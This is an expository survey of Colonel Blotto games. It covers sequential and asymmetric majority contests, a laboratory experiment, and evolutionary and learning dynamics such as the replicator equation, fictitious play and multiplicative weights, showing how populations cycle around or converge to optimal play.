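The majority game becomes much simpler when battles are fought in sequence and chance affects each one. *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games* (Klumpp and Konrad, 2018) studies a contest with an odd number of battles that ends as soon as one player has won a majority. US presidential primaries and best-of-seven playoff series have this form. Both players start with fixed budgets, and before each battle they see the earlier results and what the opponent has left. Spending more on a battle improves the odds of winning it, but the returns must diminish sufficiently, which excludes the classic rule that the larger force always wins.

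In equilibrium, each player spends 1/N of the original budget on every battle that takes place. Players have a reason to save, because a late battle in a close contest may decide the outcome, but also a reason to spend early, because the contest may end before they can use their savings. Klumpp and Konrad prove that these incentives exactly balance.

Suppose two players with budgets of 6 and 3 play a best-of-three contest, and each player's chance of winning a battle equals their share of the resources spent there. The players spend 2 and 1 each time, so the stronger one wins each battle with probability 2/3 and the contest with probability 20/27, or about 74%. If the stronger player loses the first battle, their chance of winning the contest falls to 4/9. Their chance of winning the next battle is still 2/3, so an early win creates no momentum. In models where players can add to their budgets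 between battles, they spend more in the early battles, and the winners of those battles gain momentum.

Solomon independently found the same equilibrium for a narrower class of battles, and the three authors published a joint paper in 2019. Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail (2022) report in *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games* that a later model of election campaigns, in which the candidates' relative popularity changes over time, also leads to even spending.

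### When one battlefield is worth more

Under the number objective with equal budgets, a battlefield worth twice as much as another should get twice as many soldiers on average, provided that no battlefield is too valuable. Under the majority objective, allocating soldiers in proportion to value can be a serious mistake.

*Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields* (Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with battlefields worth 2, 1, 1 and 1 points and divisible budgets of 5 soldiers. If the aim is to maximize the expected value won, a strategy is optimal if it sends the large battlefield a uniform amount between 0 and 4 and each small one a uniform amount between 0 and 2. An opponent who replies with 3 soldiers on the large battlefield and 2 on a small one wins the small one for certain and the large one with probability 3/4. Together these two are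 worth 3 of the 5 points, so the opponent wins the contest 75% of the time, even though the reply's expected value is only 2.5 points, half of the total.

In what Montero's group calls an apex game, one battlefield is large and the rest are small, and a player wins by taking either the large one and any small one, or all the small ones. The group studied two games, one of which had battlefields worth 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and gave each player 120 indivisible tokens.

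The first game has 302,621 possible allocations and the second has 9,381,251. To keep the calculation manageable, the method treats the small battlefields as interchangeable and starts with a small set of allocations. It solves the game restricted to that set, adds the excluded allocations that do best against the solution, and repeats until no excluded allocation can win more than half the time. The resulting equilibria use 1,479 types of allocation in the first game and 821 in the second.

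Players in these equilibria give the large battlefield a greater share of their tokens than its share of the total value. It holds 40% of the value in the first game and receives 50% of the tokens on average; in the second, it holds 43% and receives 58%. Players also hedge by sending tokens to more battlefields than they need to win. Concentrating on just enough battlefields to win is risky because losing one of them can lose the whole contest.

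The researchers then ran an experiment with 148 undergraduates at the University of Nottingham. Each student played one of the two apex games or a version with three equal battlefields, for 45 rounds against the same anonymous opponent. The winner of each round earned £0.50, and both players saw both allocations afterwards. In the table, a minimal allocation sends tokens only to a bare winning set. For the game with three equal battlefields, the "large" battlefield is the one listed first on the screen.

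| Battlefield values | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 46 | 52 | 50 |
| Large battlefield's share of total value | 33% | 40% | 43% |
| Its share of tokens in equilibrium | 33% | 50% | 58% |
| Its share of tokens in the experiment | 35% | 42% | 49% |
| Minimal allocations in equilibrium | about 7% | 6% | 8% |
| Minimal allocations in the experiment | 42% | about 32% | about 31% |
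| Success of the best reply to the students' play | 66.4% | 67.4% | 65.5% |

The students clearly gave the large battlefield a larger share of their tokens than its share of the value only in the game with five battlefields, and even there they sent it much less than in equilibrium. They also made far too many minimal allocations. With three equal battlefields, 26% of all choices were (60,60,0) in some order. If the order is random, (61,58,1) beats this allocation two times out of three, because one token is enough to win a battlefield left empty.

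Hedging became more common over the 45 rounds in all three games. In both apex games, the share of allocations that covered every battlefield came close to its equilibrium level. But the students as a group did not become consistently harder to beat. The best reply to their pooled choices in the first 15 rounds would have won 68.1%, 70.7% and 68.2% of the time in the games with three, four and five battlefields. The best reply to their choices in the last 15 rounds would have won 66.4%, 67.3% and 67.7% of the time.

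Even so, the students' pooled play was harder to exploit in the apex games than strategies with roughly uniform marginals, which could be beaten 73% of the time with four battlefields and 81% with five. Students who changed their allocations more from round to round tended to win more often. Sending more tokens to the large battlefield, as in the equilibrium, brought no clear advantage. The best reply to the students' choices sometimes put very few tokens there, so a student could do better against this group by moving further from the equilibrium.

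## Does selection keep a population at an optimal strategy?

In the six-soldier game, a population is at an optimum if 1/7 of its members play (2,2,2), 3/7 play (3,3,0) and 3/7 play (4,1,1). Under selection, nobody calculates a strategy, and types become more common when they do well.

Selection eliminates types that belong to no optimal strategy. Averaged over a long enough period, the remaining types' shares of the population come to match an optimal strategy, but the shares themselves usually keep circling the optimum without getting closer to it.

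### The replicator equation

The usual model of selection is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, derive it from simple population growth. Members of a very large population meet at random and play the game, and the number of members using type i grows at a rate equal to that type's expected payoff, fᵢ. If xᵢ is the type's share of the population and f̄ is the average payoff, then

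xᵢ' = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

where the prime means the rate of change over time. A type that earns 0.1 more than the average grows by about 10% of its current share per unit of time. Only the difference from the average matters, so a negative payoff needn't mean that anyone dies.

If the payoff is battlefields won minus battlefields lost, one member's gain is another's loss, so f̄ is always 0 and the equation becomes xᵢ' = xᵢfᵢ.

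The equation can also describe imitation. Cressman and Apaloo cite a model by Schlag in which people copy strategies that they see earning more. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) write in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* that the equation is still the most widely used in the field, but that it assumes types differ in growth only because of their payoffs in the game. That assumption would fail in Blotto if, say, people found (2,2,2) easier to remember than (4,1,1). The equation also leaves out mutation, so a type that is missing from the population never appears.

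### What counts as stable

A rest point is a state in which no share changes. It is stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the population also returns to it. Every optimal mixture is a rest point, because all the types in it earn 0. A population in which everyone plays (6,0,0) is also a rest point, because there is nobody else to copy.

Cressman and Apaloo give the standard result that a stable rest point must be a Nash equilibrium, and that if a population starts with every type present and its shares converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. Selten's "if it converges at all" is the same condition, and convergence is the hard part.

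In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a test that doesn't require following the shares over time. As Sandholm explains, they imagined a population whose members all play the same mixed strategy, and a small group of mutants who all play another. As before, U(y, x) is the expected payoff of y against x. The strategy x is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy y,

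1. U(x, x) ≥ U(y, x), and
2. if U(x, x) = U(y, x), then U(x, y) > U(y, y).

Mutants are rare, so almost every opponent plays x, and the first condition compares payoffs against x. If those payoffs are equal, the second condition compares payoffs against mutants. A neutrally stable strategy meets the same conditions with ≥ in place of > in the second, so it does at least as well as the mutants but may not drive them out.

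An ESS is always asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, so finding one would answer the question at once.

### Why Blotto has no evolutionarily stable strategy

When two players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss, U(y, x) = −U(x, y), so any strategy earns 0 against itself. Suppose x is an equilibrium strategy and another strategy y is also a best reply to it. Then U(y, x) = U(x, x) = 0, so U(x, y) = 0. The second ESS condition requires U(x, y) > U(y, y), but both are 0, so x is not an ESS. An ESS in such a game must therefore be the only best reply to itself.

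An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) would have to be pure. If an equilibrium x mixes several types, each of those types earns exactly 0 against x, so each is also a best reply to x.

Pure strategies don't work either, at least with equal budgets and two or more battlefields of equal value. Take any allocation. If it sends different amounts to two battlefields, swap those amounts. The new allocation wins one battlefield against the old one, loses one and ties the rest. If all the amounts are equal, move one soldier from one battlefield to another, with the same result. Some other allocation always earns 0 against the original, so the original can't be an ESS. (The type (4,2,0) is no exception. It is a mixture of six allocations, and even if we treat it as a single strategy, five other types tie with it.)

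Every optimal strategy in these games is neutrally stable. If x is optimal, then U(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y, so U(y, x) ≤ 0 = U(x, x), which is the first condition, and U(x, y) ≥ 0 = U(y, y), which is the weaker version of the second. Conversely, every neutrally stable strategy is optimal, because the first condition makes it an equilibrium strategy.

Suppose everyone plays the 1/7, 3/7, 3/7 mixture by rolling a seven-sided die, and then 5% of the population switches to playing (3,3,0) every time. Both groups earn 0 on average, whether they face die-rollers or switchers, so the switchers' share stays at 5%. If the switchers play (5,1,0) instead, they earn −2/7 on average against the die-rollers and disappear.

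Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call such games null stable. When some members change strategy, the payoffs of the strategies they adopt improve by exactly as much, on balance, as those of the strategies they abandon. In a game with an ESS that uses every strategy, unlike in Blotto, the abandoned strategies gain more, which pulls the population back.

This still doesn't prove that the population fails to converge, because, as Cressman and Apaloo point out, some games with three strategies have asymptotically stable states that aren't ESSs. To find out what happens in Blotto, we have to track each strategy's share of the population over time.

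### Three types in a circle

Let r, p and s be the shares of (2,2,2), (3,3,0) and (4,1,1), and suppose nobody uses any other type. From the payoff table, the replicator equation gives

r' = r(s − p)
p' = p(r − s/3)
s' = s(p/3 − r).

The type (2,2,2) spreads when (4,1,1) is more common than (3,3,0), because it beats (4,1,1) and loses to (3,3,0) by the same margin. When all three types are present, their shares stay constant only if (4,1,1) and (3,3,0) are equally common and (2,2,2) is a third as common as either. The shares are then 1/7 for (2,2,2) and 3/7 for each of the others, which is the optimum.

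To see what happens elsewhere, take the three growth rates, s − p, r − s/3 and p/3 − r. Add the first to three times each of the others:

(s − p) + 3(r − s/3) + 3(p/3 − r) = 0.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so this is the growth rate of r·p³·s³. It is always zero, so r·p³·s³ stays at its starting value.

With three types, a population that starts away from the optimum therefore never reaches it. The product r·p³·s³ stays constant as the population changes, and it is largest at the optimum, where it equals 729/823,543, or about 0.00089. The population can't lose a type either, since the product would then fall to zero. It cycles forever through mixes with the same product, because the optimum is the only rest point with all three types present.

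The table shows one cycle for a population that starts with equal shares. The last column gives whichever of the game's seven types would earn the most against the population at that moment.

| Moment | (2,2,2) | (3,3,0) | (4,1,1) | Best reply and its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start; (2,2,2) at its highest | 33% | 33% | 33% | (3,3,0), 0.22 |
| (4,1,1) at its lowest | 19% | 58% | 23% | (3,3,0), 0.11 |
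| (3,3,0) at its highest | 9% | 64% | 27% | (4,1,1), 0.12 |
| (2,2,2) at its lowest | 4% | 48% | 48% | (4,1,1), 0.12 |
| (4,1,1) at its highest | 9% | 27% | 64% | (2,2,2), 0.37 |
| (3,3,0) at its lowest | 19% | 23% | 58% | (2,2,2), 0.34 |

After the last row, the population returns to equal shares and the cycle repeats. Each type peaks and then gives way to the type that beats it. Close to the optimum, a cycle takes about 16.6 units of time (2π√7). Cycles in which some type almost vanishes take much longer.

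So the optimum is only weakly stable. If a small disturbance pushes a population off the optimum, the population circles close to it without returning, and the next disturbance may push it onto a wider loop.

*Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games* (Alishah and Duarte, 2015) traces this kind of conserved quantity back to Vito Volterra's equations for predators and prey, whose numbers can also rise and fall in endless cycles. In Blotto, every type is both predator and prey. For example, (3,3,0) beats (2,2,2) but loses to (4,1,1).

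Cressman and Apaloo use the same kind of product in the proof that an ESS attracts nearby populations. They raise each strategy's share of the population to the power of that strategy's probability in the ESS, then multiply the results. Near an ESS, this product always increases, so the population approaches the ESS, but in the Blotto example the product stays constant.

### The average over a lap

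The shares never settle at the optimum, but their averages over time approach it. The growth rate of r is s − p, so over a period of length T, the logarithm of r changes by T times the average of s − p. But r stays between 4% and 33% on the loop in the table, so its logarithm can only change by a limited amount, however large T is. The average of s − p must therefore shrink towards zero as T grows. The same argument applied to p shows that the average of r − s/3 also shrinks towards zero.

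On average, then, s equals p and r is a third of each, so r averages 1/7 and p and s each average 3/7. The averages over one complete lap are exactly these values.

In *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, Biggar and Shames (2024) describe the convergence of averages as one of the most famous classical results on these dynamics, but distinguish it from day-to-day behavior. In Blotto, this difference means that the population is as hard to exploit as an optimal player only if its opponents can't time their choices. An outsider who plays one type against random members for a whole lap earns at most 0 on average, just as against an optimal player. But an outsider who knows the current shares can always earn more than 0. For example, when 64% of the population plays (4,1,1), a player of (2,2,2) gains 0.37 of a battlefield per game.

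### Types that always tie

The type (4,2,0) ties on average with (2,2,2), (3,3,0), (4,1,1) and itself, so in a population of these four types its growth rate is always zero and its share, q, never changes. The other three types still circle with r·p³·s³ constant, now around the point where their shares are (1 − q)/7, 3(1 − q)/7 and 3(1 − q)/7. They circle more slowly than before because some of their games are against (4,2,0), with which they tie on average. If half of the population plays (4,2,0), a small loop takes about 33 units of time instead of 16.6.

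This may seem odd, because (4,2,0) is an optimal strategy all by itself. But an optimal strategy only guarantees its user against losing on average, and selection rewards winning. If 1% of the population starts with (4,2,0), then 1% will have it for ever. The same is true of members who roll the seven-sided die. They earn 0 against all these types, so they neither spread nor decline, however badly the others are playing. (In Sigmund (1987), in *Game Dynamics, Mixed Strategies and Gradient Systems*, this is part of a more general pattern: whenever a population contains more kinds of player than there are pure strategies, the replicator equation has an additional conserved quantity.)

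A population of (4,2,0) players is at rest only because each member shuffles the three amounts before every game. If each member always uses the same order instead, the population can cycle even though everyone divides their soldiers into the same three amounts. For example, suppose only the orders (4,2,0), (2,0,4) and (0,4,2) are present. The first beats the second by two battlefields to one, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. The shares of the three orders then circle around 1/3 each, and their product stays constant.

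The fifth type that appears in optimal strategies is (3,2,1), whose share we call w. Its growth rate is (s − p)/3, a third of the growth rate of (2,2,2), so the two rise and fall together. The growth rates of (3,3,0) and (4,1,1) now depend on w too, but r·p³·s³ is still constant, as are p·s·w and q. Each of these three conserved quantities corresponds to one of the three strategies whose averages make up all the optimal ones. Together they confine the population to a closed curve, so it still cycles unless it starts at a rest point. The average shares over a cycle again form an optimal strategy, but which one depends on the starting shares.

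### Which types die out

The other two types, (5,1,0) and (6,0,0), appear in no optimal strategy. Let a and b be their shares. They lose to several of the other types and so help those types grow. When all seven types are present, r·p³·s³ is no longer constant. It grows at the rate

2a + 5b.

The product therefore rises as long as anyone plays either type. But it can't exceed 729/823,543, so the total of 2a + 5b over all time is finite, and both shares must shrink to zero.

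Suppose all seven types start at 1/7. The product then starts at 1/823,543 and can rise by a factor of at most 729, so 2a + 5b can never exceed the natural logarithm of 729, which is about 6.6. If (5,1,0) alone accounted for that total, it could keep a share of 10% for at most about 33 units of time.

While the losing types last, their losses push the rest of the population towards the optimum, as measured by r·p³·s³. This movement stops when the losing types are gone, and the population then usually circles on whatever loop it has reached.

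In *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, Boone and Piliouras (2019) show that whether a population reaches equilibrium can depend on its starting shares. They add a fourth option, "Fork", to rock-paper-scissors, and it loses 10 points to each of the other three. If all four start at 1/4, Fork dies out and the population converges to the equilibrium of 1/3 each of rock, paper and scissors. If the other three start at 3/16, 5/16 and 1/4, and Fork at 1/4, Fork dies out again but the population ends up in a repeating cycle. The first population converges only because rock, paper and scissors start out equally common and stay that way.

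Some losing types also take much longer to disappear than others. (6,0,0) loses at least 1/3 on average to every other type, so its share shrinks at a guaranteed rate. But (5,1,0) ties with (4,2,0) and (3,3,0). If almost everyone plays (4,2,0), players of (5,1,0) rarely meet anyone who beats them, so they can take arbitrarily long to disappear. If only (5,1,0) and (4,2,0) are present, their shares never change.

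Biggar and Shames address this by looking for the smallest set of states that attracts all nearby populations uniformly, meaning there is a common limit on how long they take to get close. They prove that this set depends only on which strategies beat or tie with which, not on the margins. For the payoff table, their theorem gives the set of all populations without (6,0,0). This set still includes populations with (5,1,0), even though selection eventually removes (5,1,0) from every population that starts with all seven types.

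### Larger games

The same argument works for any number of types. Let x* be an optimal strategy that uses type i with probability xᵢ*, and let x be the current state of the population. The relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between them is

D = Σ xᵢ* ln(xᵢ*/xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the types that x* uses. D is zero when x equals x* and positive otherwise, so it serves as a kind of distance. (For the 1/7, 3/7, 3/7 mixture, it is a constant minus one seventh of the logarithm of r·p³·s³.) Since the logarithm of xᵢ grows at the rate fᵢ, D changes at the rate

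D' = −Σ xᵢ*fᵢ = −U(x*, x).

An optimal strategy never loses on average, so U(x*, x) ≥ 0 and D never rises. What happens next depends on who is present:

- If x* uses every type in the population, each of them earns exactly 0 against x*. Then U(x*, x) = 0 and D is constant. The population gets no closer to x*.
- If some type in the population loses to x*, then D falls until that type is gone.

Any type that appears in no optimal strategy loses to at least one optimal strategy, so selection removes all such types from a population that starts with every type present. Every other type survives, because it is used in some optimal strategy x*, and D would grow without limit if its share approached zero.

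In the game with 120 soldiers and six battlefields, selection therefore eliminates every allocation that sends more than 40 soldiers to one battlefield and leaves all the others, about 64 million.

The paths of the surviving strategies are harder to describe in larger games. With three strategies, the states at a given distance from x* form a closed curve, and Boone and Piliouras prove that the population always returns exactly to its starting point if some equilibrium uses all three. With more strategies, these states can form a surface with many dimensions, and a path on it may not return exactly to its starting point.

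Poincaré recurrence does hold in general. From almost every starting state, the population returns arbitrarily close to that state infinitely often. Georgios Piliouras and Jeff Shamma proved this in 2014 for zero-sum games between separate populations, if some equilibrium uses every strategy. Their theorem did not settle the case of a single population that plays against itself. Such a population corresponds to two populations with identical shares, and these pairs are so rare among all possible pairs that "almost every" could exclude them all. Boone and Piliouras extended the result to this case in 2019. They also proved the converse, that a single population with every strategy present is recurrent only if some equilibrium uses every strategy.

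The proof uses two facts. First, D is constant, so no share can approach zero and the population stays within a bounded region. Second, the dynamics preserve volume if we measure the state by the logarithms of the ratios between shares, such as ln(p/r) and ln(s/r). A small cloud of starting states may therefore stretch and bend as it moves, but its volume stays the same. Because the region is bounded, the cloud must eventually overlap a place it has already been, and so must any smaller cloud inside it.

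Boone and Piliouras illustrate this with a simulation of rock-paper-scissors. They start with a square of initial states, which gradually winds into a long spiral with the same area, because wider and narrower loops take different amounts of time.

Preserving volume also rules out convergence more directly. If a rest point with every type present attracted all the states around it, the volume of those states would shrink to zero. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, makes this argument for two separate populations, where it holds whatever the payoffs are. He calls it the dynamic counterpart of Selten's theorem that games between two separate populations have no mixed ESS. Boone and Piliouras show that, for a single population, volume is preserved only if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

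Akin and Losert had worked out much of the one-population case by 1984. Their paper *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-sum games* identified the conserved quantity and showed that strategies outside every equilibrium disappear, although it didn't prove recurrence. Conservative systems of this kind are usually structurally unstable, meaning that a small change in the equations can turn the loops into spirals. Akin and Losert concluded that such a model is appropriate only if conservation is essential to the underlying theory, not an accident of how the equations were written.

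Blotto's rules guarantee only part of this condition. They make the game constant-sum, since a battlefield won by one side is lost by the other, but they don't require a population to adjust continuously or exactly in proportion to payoffs. Hofbauer notes that in Maynard Smith's variant of the dynamics, which divides the growth rates by a measure of average payoff, the equilibria of constant-sum games attract populations from any starting point. By contrast, Cheung proves in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that if players adjust in steps of a fixed size, however small, the shares move towards the edge, where some strategies all but vanish.

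## Which ways of learning converge to optimal play?

Under the replicator equation, a population in the six-soldier game cycles around the optimum, because its members only copy each other, at rates proportional to payoffs. Other ways of revising a strategy lead to optimal play in the same game, although with some of them only the average of past play converges.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed the oldest of these rules, fictitious play, around 1950. Two players play the game repeatedly, and in each round each player chooses a best reply to the opponent's past choices, as if the opponent would repeat one of them at random.

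Suppose both players start the six-soldier game with (2,2,2) and change type only when another type does strictly better against the record of past play. They use only three of the seven available types. They play (3,3,0) for 7 rounds, (4,1,1) for 9 and (2,2,2) for 5, then repeat the cycle with runs of 21, 23 and 9 rounds, and again with runs of 31, 32 and 12. After 150 rounds, the record is 18% (2,2,2), 39% (3,3,0) and 43% (4,1,1), compared with an optimum of 14%, 43% and 43%. The best reply to this record earns only 0.04 battlefields per round.

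The record converges, but the players' behaviour doesn't settle down. Their runs get longer and longer, and an opponent who understood the rule could beat them in almost every round.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the record converges to optimal play in every finite constant-sum game. To see how fast this happens in the example, let M be the total payoff that the best type would have earned against the whole record, so M/t is its average after t rounds. A type ties with itself, so playing it leaves its own total unchanged. M therefore rises only around a switch, when the players notice one round late that another type has overtaken theirs. Each switch adds a similar amount to M, and the runs between switches lengthen in proportion to M. The number of rounds then grows like M², and the average M/t shrinks like 1/√t, so halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

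Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is always at least this fast. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found a counterexample, but it relied on breaking ties in the least helpful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a game with ten strategies and no ties after the first round where the error shrinks only as t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to t^(−1/k) for every whole number k ≥ 2, using (k + 1)² − 5 strategies. With k = 4, which uses 20 strategies, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds.

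These games were specially built and are not Blotto games. Abernethy and colleagues cite a proof that the faster rate holds for weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors, like the cycle of three types here, when both players start the same way and break ties the same way. For Blotto games in general, Robinson's proof guarantees only a much slower rate, which is t^(−1/54) when each player has 28 possible allocations.

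### Gradual best response

In a population, suppose that a fraction h of the members revise their strategies at each step, and all of them switch to the current best reply, b. The population state x then becomes

(1 − h)x + hb.

Fictitious play follows the same formula, with x as the record of past play and h = 1/(t + 1). If h is small and the steps are frequent, the population follows the best-response dynamics, x' = b − x.

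*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) outlines a 1998 proof by Christopher Harris that these dynamics converge in constant-sum games. The idea is to track V, the payoff of the best reply against the current population. V is zero at an optimum and positive everywhere else. As the population moves towards b, the payoff of b changes at the rate

U(b, b) − U(b, x) = 0 − V.

So V' = −V, and V falls by 63% per unit of time. If another type replaces b as the best reply, the same equation applies to the new one. When (2,2,2), (3,3,0) and (4,1,1) start with equal shares, V falls from 0.22 to below 0.002 in five units of time.

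This rule also selects one of the infinitely many optima. In any population of the five types that appear in optimal strategies, (4,2,0) and (3,2,1) are never best replies away from an optimum, because (4,2,0) always earns 0 and (3,2,1) earns a third of what (2,2,2) earns. Nobody switches to either, so both disappear and the shares of the other three types approach 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. This happens even if 99% of the population starts with (4,2,0) and 1% with (3,3,0). The set of optimal states is stable, but the state in which everyone plays (4,2,0) is not.

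Some of the Blotto literature seems to contradict this. *The Emergence of League and Sub-League Structure in the Population Lotto Game* (Artiglio, Youkhana and Nishimura, 2022) states that best-response dynamics in General Lotto games tend away from equilibrium. If everyone sends x soldiers to every battlefield, a player does better by sending slightly more than x to most battlefields and nothing to a few. Everyone else can then respond in the same way.

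Their argument describes a population that jumps all at once, with h = 1. In the six-soldier game, a population of (3,3,0) players would all switch to (4,1,1), then to (2,2,2), then back to (3,3,0), and V would never fall below 1/3. With a small fixed h, the population gets close to the optimum but keeps overshooting it. Convergence requires h to shrink over time, as in fictitious play, or adjustment to be continuous. (Their game also has infinitely many strategies, so an exact best reply may not exist.)

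### Choosing from the full list

Finding a best reply takes a lot of information. Under a pairwise-comparison rule, a member picks one type at random from the full list of types and compares its payoff with that of their own. If the new type earns more, the member switches at a rate proportional to the difference. Writing [z]₊ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise,

xᵢ' = Σⱼ xⱼ[fᵢ − fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [fⱼ − fᵢ]₊.

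If members instead pick another member at random and consider that person's type, each term is multiplied by that type's share of the population, and the equation becomes the replicator equation. Members compare types the same way in both cases, but the population converges if the candidate types come from the list and cycles if they come from other members.

The Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule also uses the full list, but members compare the candidate with the population's average payoff, f̄:

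xᵢ' = [fᵢ − f̄]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [fⱼ − f̄]₊.

In Blotto, f̄ is 0. Let G be the sum of all the positive payoffs and E the square root of the sum of their squares. New arrivals change the payoffs, but their effect on E cancels out, because any mixture earns 0 against itself. Departures shrink all payoffs at the rate G, which leaves

E' = −G·E.

G is at least as large as E, so E is at most 1/t after time t. This means no type can then earn more than 1/t against the population.

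Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that populations playing stable games converge to the set of Nash equilibria from any starting point, under a wide range of rules for switching strategies. Stable games include all constant-sum games. But populations may not converge under a rule that merely favours better payoffs, and the general results also require a condition on the switching rates called integrability.

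### Noisy choices and mutation

To allow for mistakes, the logit rule assumes that a member who revises picks type i with probability proportional to e^(fᵢ/η), where η measures the noise. If η is 0.1, a type that earns 0.1 battlefields more than another attracts about 2.7 times as many revisers. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) traces the repeated-game version, stochastic fictitious play, to a 1993 paper by Fudenberg and Kreps.

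A logit chooser acts as if maximising expected payoff plus η times the entropy of their choices, −Σ yᵢ ln yᵢ, which is larger when the choices are more varied. The entropy term ensures that there is a single rest point and that the population converges to it. But the rest point isn't optimal, because some members still choose poor types.

| Share at the rest point | (2,2,2) | (3,3,0) | (4,1,1) | (3,2,1) | (4,2,0) | (5,1,0) | Best reply's payoff |
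|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1 | 7% | 34% | 21% | 15% | 21% | 2% | 0.05 |
| Limit as η falls to 0 | 5% | 29% | 29% | 14% | 23% | 0% | 0 |

As the noise goes to zero, the rest point approaches the optimal mixture with the highest entropy. Exact best replies instead lead to an optimal mixture that doesn't include (4,2,0).

Mutation has a similar effect on the replicator equation. Suppose there are K types, and members also switch to a random type at rate μ:

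xᵢ' = xᵢfᵢ + μ(1/K − xᵢ).

Let x̂ be the rest point and D the relative entropy from x̂ to the current state x. Then

D' = −(μ/K) Σ (xᵢ/x̂ᵢ + x̂ᵢ/xᵢ − 2).

A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, so D falls until the population reaches x̂. With three types and μ = 0.01, the shares of (2,2,2), (3,3,0) and (4,1,1) settle at 14.3%, 43.5% and 42.2%, very close to the optimum. Less mutation brings the rest point closer to the optimum but slows convergence.

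Random shocks to payoffs can push a population away from optimal play. *Multiple-Trial Conflicts and Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Imhof, 2008) studies the replicator equation with randomly fluctuating growth rates, and notes that the only stationary states are those in which everyone uses the same strategy. In classic Blotto, if the shocks to different strategies are independent and equally large, they increase the population's average distance from an optimum that uses every strategy present, so the population tends to spiral outwards.

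### Finite populations

So far, we have assumed a population large enough for chance to average out. In a finite population, strategies' shares also change because some members happen to have more imitators or offspring than others. Biologists call this drift.

If each generation of N members is a random sample of the previous one, drift near an optimum that uses all K types raises D by about (K − 1)/(2N) per generation. With 1,000 members and three types, drift takes roughly 100 generations to move the population from the optimum to the loop that passes through equal shares. On wider loops, some types become rare and can die out. If (2,2,2) dies out first, (4,1,1) is likely to displace (3,3,0), leaving the whole population playing (4,1,1). Without mutation, the lost types never return.

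A population of (4,2,0) players can also drift away from that strategy. A single newcomer who plays (3,3,0) ties with everyone, so selection favors neither type, and the newcomer's type takes over by chance with probability 1/N.

In a small population, a member might also get ahead by harming the others, even at some cost to itself. Biologists call this spite. In a constant-sum game, it brings no extra advantage. Suppose one member plays y, the other N − 1 play x, and everyone plays everyone else. The first member earns u = U(y, x) on average. Each of the others earns −u in one of their N − 1 games and 0 in the rest, an average of −u/(N − 1). The first member's lead is therefore

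u + u/(N − 1) = uN/(N − 1).

This is positive only if u is positive, so a member can get ahead only by winning. If x is optimal, u can't be positive, so no newcomer has an advantage on average.

### Infinitely many allocations

With whole soldiers, the number of allocations is finite, so these convergence proofs apply. If soldiers can be divided, there are infinitely many allocations, and payoffs jump when a tie is broken. For example, against a population that always plays (2,2,2), changing from (2,2,2) to (2.01, 2.01, 1.98) raises the payoff from 0 to 1.

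Anderson, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets*, use dissipativity theory, which tracks a population's distance from equilibrium as if it were stored energy. They prove that the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule and a broad class of pairwise-comparison rules still converge in infinite constant-sum games if payoffs vary continuously. Continuous Blotto fails this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover it. (That doesn't prove that a Blotto population would fail to converge.)

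The condition matters in the war of attrition, where the player who waits longer wins and both players' payoffs fall with the time until the first one quits. Anderson and colleagues show that the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule converges if players choose from any finite list of waiting times, but not if they can choose any time up to a limit. In their example, 22% of players at equilibrium wait exactly until the limit, but a time drawn at random from the whole range almost never equals the limit.

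Continuous Blotto with unequal budgets might have the same problem, since the weaker side's optimal strategy allocates exactly zero to some battlefields. A finer grid of allocations may not help either. Bichler and Ghosh give a two-battlefield game in which an exact equilibrium on the grid can be far from optimal in the continuous game. However fine the grid is, one player can gain 1/12 of the total value by choosing an allocation that isn't on it.

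Anderson and colleagues restore convergence in the war of attrition by replacing the jump in payoffs at a tie with a steep but continuous curve. The same change would make Blotto's payoffs continuous and keep the game constant-sum, so their theorem would apply. Players still have to adjust promptly. In one of the paper's simulations, players reacted to payoffs with a lag, and the smoothed war of attrition oscillated persistently.

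### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights is a discrete-time learning rule that approximates the replicator equation when its step size ε is very small. A player gives every strategy a weight, chooses each strategy with probability proportional to its weight, and after every round multiplies the weight of strategy i by e^(εfᵢ).

But any fixed step size, however small, drives play outwards, as Cheung proved. To see why, suppose both players start alike and some optimum x* uses every type they play. The optimum then earns exactly 0 against their current mixture x, and one step changes the relative entropy from x* by

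ln Σ xᵢe^(εfᵢ).

This is never negative, and for small ε it is about ε²/2 times the variance of the payoffs. The replicator equation follows a closed loop, but each finite step goes straight and lands slightly outside it. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds the same outward movement when the players see only each other's sampled choices, while the averages over time approach an approximate equilibrium.

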